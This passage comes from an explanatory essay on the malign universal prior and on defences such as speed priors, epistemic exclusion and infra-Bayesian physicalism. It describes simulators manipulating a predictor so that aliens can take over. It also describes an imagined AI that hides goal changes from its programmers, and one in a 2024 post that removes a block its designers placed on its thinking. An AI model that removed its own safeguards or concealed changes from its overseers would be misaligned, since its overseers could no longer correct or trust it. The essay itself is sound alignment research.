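Someone who replied in the thread compared the idea to *KWIK learning* ("knows what it knows"), in which the learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times but must be accurate whenever it gives any other answer. The commenter agreed that the two were related, because both avoid relying on conclusions the learner is unsure of. The person who replied thought the approach was decent "if we're fine with only learning instrumental goals" and if the designers used bootstrapping, which presumably means having each limited agent help people build or teach the next one.

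These conditions have major drawbacks. The agent doesn't learn what its teacher ultimately wants, so nobody could leave it in charge of the distant future. When spring comes, it has to watch the teacher again before it can be much help. It could also mistake a means for an end. For example, an agent that had learned only to keep seed dry might try to stop anyone from planting the seed.

The agent must also give the correct hypothesis enough weight to notice the disagreement. Kosoy suggests in the interview that a simulation hypothesis might be a hundred bits shorter than the correct one, which would make it 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. An agent with those odds would be almost certain about its teacher and see no reason for caution. The commenter therefore treated this as a separate problem to solve first, by changing the prior so that the correct hypothesis is about as probable as the malicious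 ones.

An agent that is unsure can also ask for help. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy considers an agent that knows neither its environment nor its reward function, but can at any time let an advisor who knows both choose the next action. Kosoy proved that such an agent's total loss, compared with an agent that behaves optimally, grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the advisor's most likely action is always the best one. A follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, relaxes this assumption, but its agent can observe the reward directly and so no longer has to learn what to value.

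Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (November 2025) proposes that an AI learn what counts as good reasoning instead of learning human values. The AI would give no weight to feedback it got by manipulating people, and it would take extra care in cases where different generalisations of its training lead to different judgements, which is similar to the caution that the commenter on Taylor's post recommended. But the essay isn't about simulators or updateless agents, and it mentions malign priors only in passing. The proposal also requires the AI to expect, correctly, that most of the feedback it gets will be legitimate, and an agent that is 99.9% sure its teacher is a muman would not expect that.

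## Can the agent's beliefs be protected directly?

Neither a better policy nor a more cautious way of learning values helps an agent that is already almost certain its teacher is a muman. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep simulators from gaining so much weight in the agent's beliefs. Some propose changing the prior, and others propose changing what the agent learns from its mistakes or what it thinks about.

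### Telling the predictor that it is a predictor

Simulators have an advantage under the universal prior partly because they know that someone is feeding the data to a predictor, a fact that is not built into the prior. Reasoning from this fact is called the *anthropic update*. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers letting the predictor make the same update, so that every hypothesis starts from the fact that the data reach a predictor somewhere in the world.

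Suppose the honest hypothesis, which describes our universe directly, takes 60 bits for the physics and starting conditions, 100 bits to specify that the data come from the sensors of a thinking observer, and 20 bits to say which observer. Suppose the simulators' hypothesis takes 110 bits. The honest hypothesis is then 70 bits longer, which makes it 2⁷⁰ times less probable. If the predictor assumes that it is a predictor, the honest hypothesis no longer needs the 100 bits, so it takes only 80 bits and becomes about a billion times more probable than the simulators' hypothesis.

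It is hard to define "a predictor" in a way that works in every possible universe. The commenter on Taylor's post, apparently Kosoy, suggested an indirect method: letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code with almost no added length. A short program could then search a universe for that code and read the data there. The designers could also supply a model of physics for hypotheses to refer to just as briefly.

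Taylor objects that although the anthropic update removes the simulators' advantage in program length, they can gain an advantage in numbers by building more predictors. In Taylor's example, a person in a sealed room will think for a year and then report some conclusions. Other people don't want to wait, so they give a predictor some data *x* and use it to predict what the person will say. Aliens elsewhere in the universe guess *x*, build their own predictors, and feed them *x* followed by a message that would help the aliens take over if the humans' predictor forecast it. If there are 999 alien predictors for every natural one, 99.9% of the predictors that have seen *x* will see the aliens' message next. The humans' predictor has no evidence about which of these predictors it is, so it forecasts the message.

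Excluding predictors that run inside computer simulations wouldn't help, because the aliens could use *zoos*, the real planets mentioned in the last section. On each planet, a real person would sit in a sealed room while hidden nanobots influenced what the person said.

### Giving more weight to predictors that matter

The importance weighting from the last section could offset the zoos' greater numbers, because each predictor would count according to how much depends on the decisions people make with it. If a natural Earth matters a million times as much as a zoo, 999 zoos together have about a thousandth of its weight, and the aliens would need a million zoos to match it.

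This is stake weighting applied to forecasts instead of choices, so it could protect a system that only makes forecasts, such as Matolcsi's Oracle. The forecasts would be right where they mattered, though wrong on most of the planets where anyone made them.

As the last section explained, this is difficult because someone must specify what matters before the predictor has learned anything. If the designers' measure counted worthless regions of space, the aliens could give each zoo one of those regions and bring the odds back to 999 to 1. Taylor compares specifying what matters this early to trading with aliens before you know what space and other resources are worth to you.

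### Penalising computation

It shouldn't be necessary to think about aliens to predict what one person in a room will say. A *speed prior* tries to keep the predictor's attention on the room by penalising programs that take a long time to run. In a simple version, a program *n* bits long that runs for *t* steps has weight

$$\frac{2^{-n}}{t}=2^{-(n+\log_2 t)}$$

so each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit. Xu's program for a Game of Life universe was about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. If it has to run for 10¹⁰⁰ steps before its inhabitants write anything, the penalty adds another 332 bits.

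The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) contains the first proofs of how well such priors predict. The paper's variant can predict any sequence whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. Unlike the universal prior, this variant is computable, but computing it takes doubly exponential time, far too long for practical use. As with the universal prior, a guarantee of good predictions overall doesn't rule out simulators.

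The penalty also applies to benign hypotheses. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one reader recommended a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Another replied that a time limit would usually rule out our own universe, because it takes too much computation to simulate. The remaining programs would be shortcuts, and the best of them might be a more efficient prediction method with its own prior. The first reader wasn't worried, because scientists also rely on approximations. The second answered that if the programs aren't meant to describe reality, nobody can be sure that they will work in new situations or that they have no goals of their own.

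Taylor expects the simulators to survive as shortcuts. A program could use the laws of physics and a general method of reasoning to predict what aliens would do without simulating their universe. It could then estimate how likely it is that Earth is a zoo, much as an astronomer estimates a star's lifetime without simulating its atoms. Such a program could be short and fast. A commenter asked how it could determine what the aliens would write without simulating them, and nobody in the thread answered.

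The same question came up in the discussion of nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). The objection about computing power described earlier also applies to speed priors, because simulators need a gap between the power required to use a prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. A participant agreed that a malign hypothesis has to use a more efficient algorithm than the predictor it is trying to influence, but thought this was easy because most problems can be solved by many algorithms, some vastly faster than others. Nobody has worked out how severe a speed penalty would have to be to close the gap without also ruling out honest reasoning.

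Christiano suggested that neural networks without weight sharing are probably safe because they penalise long computations so severely. Each step of computation has its own parameters, and training has to set every one correctly. The information needed to specify a computation therefore grows in proportion to its number of steps, and no short rule can make the network simulate a whole civilisation. Convolutional networks, by contrast, apply the same parameters at every point of an image. Taylor notes that a large enough one could simulate the Game of Life, and thinks it would have the same problem as the universal prior.

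### Learning from failed predictions

An agent could also keep its prior and let experience correct it. Suppose the odds that it is a copy start at 999 to 1, and it is 99.9% sure that if it is a copy, the simulators will intervene today. Nothing happens. An uneventful day was certain for the original but had only a 0.1% chance for a copy, so the odds become

$$\frac{999}{1}\times\frac{0.001}{1}\approx 1$$

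The agent now thinks it is about equally likely to be the original or a copy. After a second day like this, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it is the original.

Learning is much slower if the simulators intervene less often. If a copy has a 1% chance of seeing an intervention each day, it takes almost 690 uneventful days for the odds to become even. If the simulators wait for the decisive moment, the copies and the original see equally uneventful days until it arrives, so the odds don't change before then. One reader of Wyeth's post pointed out that a malign hypothesis can also make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to take, because those predictions are rarely tested.

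Christiano hoped that an AI could learn something more general. He had commented on Arbital that even an AI almost certain of being in a simulation should give up the idea after about a hundred failed predictions. If an AI is less certain and makes only a few errors, people can correct them as they occur, which limits the total damage as long as a few errors can't be disastrous. Christiano called this condition very hard to meet, because all of the AI's prediction systems could make the same error at once and keep making it until a person stepped in.

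Yudkowsky replied that the belief might be true, because simulators could really be running the copies, and he wanted a safeguard that works even then.

Christiano thought that calling such beliefs true or false assumed too much philosophy. He thought the mistake was to give every observer equal weight, which AIXI doesn't do. AIXI considers every computable way of predicting, including some simple ones that reject the simulation argument, so these always keep some weight and gain more when they predict well. Christiano was unsure whether AIXI would put the chance of being in a simulation at 50% or 99.999%, but was confident that the figure wouldn't have more than twenty nines. He also doubted that existing machine learning techniques would lead to extreme confidence in a simulation.

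The two positions have different implications for an AI that has gone through a hundred important moments without interference. The rule "expect nothing unusual" has been right every time, so Christiano's learner would keep following it. But suppose simulators have made a million copies with the same uneventful history and will intervene at the next important moment. The rule will then fail for almost every instance that follows it, but still be right in the base world. The AI should drop the rule if a good forecast is one that is right for most instances, but keep it if a good forecast is one that serves the people who built the original.

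Arbital also recommends a safeguard that doesn't depend on correcting the AI's beliefs. An AI should not be able to cause a catastrophe just because it believes something about its environment. Before it does anything drastic, it might also need a direct signal, such as its programmers pressing a switch. Distant simulators can give the AI false ideas about what its programmers want, but they can't press the switch in the base world. The programmers could still decide wrongly, especially if they relied on the AI's forecasts.

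### Not thinking about aliens at all

Yudkowsky's main recommendation is to build the first advanced AIs so that they don't think about distant superintelligences. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* gives several reasons besides the risk that an AI will conclude it is in a simulation. To predict a hostile superintelligence, the AI might have to simulate one in detail, and the simulated mind might find a way to take control of the system running it. The AI might also imagine a distant mind that threatens to do something terrible unless the AI changes its goals and hides the change from its programmers. And if the AI modelled an alien civilisation closely enough, the simulated aliens might be conscious and suffer.

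Yudkowsky thinks little would be lost by keeping an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences. Some AIs may eventually act independently on a very large scale, but no known task requires a more limited AI to consider the subject. The exclusion would still be difficult to design because the subject comes up naturally. For instance, an AI that wondered why astronomers have found no sign of aliens would soon consider what advanced aliens might do.

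Christiano thought it would be pretty futile to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering possibilities that people can already imagine, and was much more optimistic about straightforward ways of preventing the problem. He found the danger of simulating a hostile mind particularly unconvincing. In his view, it would matter only if speculating about aliens was a far more effective way to develop powerful AI than anything people were already doing, which would mean human progress had been hopelessly slow. An AI with enough computing power to simulate such a mind would probably also be thinking about how to think, so the important question would be whether it could judge its own weaknesses accurately, which designers have to get right in any case. He also worried that researchers would stop listening to warnings about AI if many of them sounded crazy and turned out to be wrong.

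Yudkowsky replied that the danger arises for an AI that is very powerful but designed to use only a fraction of its abilities. If it simulates a smaller, hostile mind that has no such limits, that mind might do what the AI was designed not to do. He agreed that this wasn't the first risk to describe to a sceptic.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* (2024) argues that a capable AI would itself remove the exclusion. In the paper's example, an AI has a single limited task, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. Its designers have made it care about humanity and blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI then reads *True Names*, a Vernor Vinge story in which hackers hunt a mysterious criminal whose delayed replies suggest that the signals may come from outside Earth.

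In the story, the AI wonders whether the people giving it instructions are really human. People more or less take each other's humanity for granted because they are so alike, but the AI is a different kind of thing and has to check. When it tries to consider distant superintelligences, it notices a block that stops it. Its designers probably put the block there to protect it, but aliens who had already taken control and were posing as humans would want the same block. Because the AI cares about real humans, it feels obliged to find out, so it removes the block.

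The post recommends making the AI good at resisting manipulation instead, though its author admits to having no idea how and concedes that one story doesn't prove every capable AI would behave this way. An AI that couldn't inspect its own thinking, or had no reason to doubt its designers, might leave the block alone.

Even a block that stayed in place would work only against simulators the AI recognises as simulators. It wouldn't have helped the agent with the black-box world model, which received a forecast of disaster without thinking about aliens.

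### Looking for yourself in the world

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel try to change what the agent's hypotheses are about. An agent like AIXI needs hypotheses that predict what its camera will show, so each one must include a *bridge rule* that translates the physical world into camera images. Simulators benefit because they can arrange for hypotheses that include them to need a much shorter bridge rule.

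Bridge rules also cause stranger mistakes. If someone throws a towel over its camera, an agent like AIXI will take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, because "every pixel is black" is a very short condition to add to a hypothesis about camera images. But a towel covering a camera is an extremely complicated event to describe in terms of particles, and no physicist would expect it to change the laws of nature.

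An *infra-Bayesian* agent represents what it doesn't know with hypotheses that can each be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It judges a policy by the policy's worst expected result within the set. Suppose the agent sees a stream of bits in which every second bit follows a pattern and it doesn't know how to predict the others. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to those other bits, and if the probabilities are badly wrong, it may never learn the pattern. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt a hypothesis that describes the pattern and assumes nothing about the other bits.

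*Physicalism* here means that a hypothesis describes the world from the outside, without mentioning the agent's camera. It covers the possible states of the physical universe, the possible outputs of every computer program, and how the two are connected. The agent knows its own source code, so it checks whether that code is running in the universe the hypothesis describes, and on what inputs. If the code is running somewhere with "a red room" as its latest input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

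The agent finds out which programs a universe is running by using a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform*. For a program that outputs either 0 or 1, it compares how the physical world would look in each case. If the output makes no difference to the world, the agent has no evidence that the program is running. If the world would look completely different, the program must be running. In between, the overlap limits the probability that it is not:

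$$P(\text{not running})\le\sum_{s}\min\{P_0(s),\,P_1(s)\}$$

Here *P*₀(*s*) and *P*₁(*s*) are the probabilities of physical state *s* if the output is 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 70% if the output is 0 and 20% if it is 1. The smaller probability of the lamp being on is 20%, and the smaller probability of its being off is 30%. These add up to 50%, so the chance that the program isn't running is at most 50%.

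### What physicalism does to simulators

An honest physicalist hypothesis doesn't need a bridge rule, so simulators no longer benefit from having a shorter one. Kosoy and Appel say that simulators could still attack an agent with physicalist hypotheses, but the malign hypotheses would not be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. The agent could then protect itself by requiring its plausible hypotheses to agree before acting, as in the proposal to learn only a teacher's instrumental goals.

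The number of copies doesn't matter either. If a universe runs the agent's code on a given input, running it 999 times counts the same as running it once. Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP that there is no clear way to count copies. Two servers in different rooms might count as two, but it is less clear how to count one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with unusually thick wires. A simulator would therefore gain nothing by adding identical copies, nor would Taylor's aliens by building more zoos that show their predictors the same things. If the natural Earth and the zoos are in the same universe, the agent's code still receives both the person's real answer and the aliens' message. The theory doesn't use the number of zoos to decide which the agent should expect.

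Physicalist agents also ignore some copies with fake memories. The agent takes responsibility for what it does after a series of observations only if the universe has also run its code at every earlier point in the series. If a simulator creates a copy with ten years of invented memories, the agent doesn't treat the copy's behaviour as its own choice, because the simulator hasn't run the agent's code through those ten years. An ordinary updateless agent also chooses its policy in advance, but it would treat the copy's behaviour as its own choice. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent responsible for such copies couldn't trust its own memory and so couldn't be guaranteed to learn anything.

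The theory's oddest consequence is the *monotonicity principle*, under which an agent can never prefer that a program not run. A more detailed description of the universe might always reveal that the program is running after all, and the agent prepares for the worst case. So it can't treat a simulation of someone suffering as worse than no simulation. A selfish agent that follows the principle judges a universe by how well its best-off copy is doing there, and regards death as the worst outcome. It seems to follow that a simulator couldn't threaten this agent by punishing copies in a universe where the original was doing well, but could bribe it by rewarding a single copy lavishly. Most people think some lives are worse than nothing, so an AI that followed the principle would not fully share their values. Kosoy and Appel suggest several explanations, including that their theory is wrong in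 some way.

Their theorems are mainly about the bridge transform and assume that the sets involved are finite. They prove that every hypothesis has a bridge transform and that making a hypothesis more precise never makes the result less informative. They also show that when an ordinary boundary separates the agent from its environment, and the environment doesn't simulate the agent in situations that never happen, the theory gives each policy the same evaluation as the standard theory.

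They haven't proved any *regret bounds*, which would limit how much worse the agent does than one that knew the truth from the start. They also haven't specified a prior over physicalist hypotheses, so their conclusion about simulators rests on an informal argument. Kosoy conjectures on AXRP that two physicalist agents in the same universe would reach the same beliefs from the same evidence. If so, an AI could not conclude that it was in a simulation when a user with the same evidence had no reason to. In Matolcsi's story, the Oracle and the farmer on the border disagree in this way.

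AIXI can't discover physicalism by itself, because a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code and no finite program can implement AIXI. Kosoy thinks that an agent with access to a computer might discover it, if the computer can run a short version of the agent's own code.

Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, having made little progress on its open problems but found no new ones. Kosoy still considered the monotonicity principle the strongest objection and said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange.
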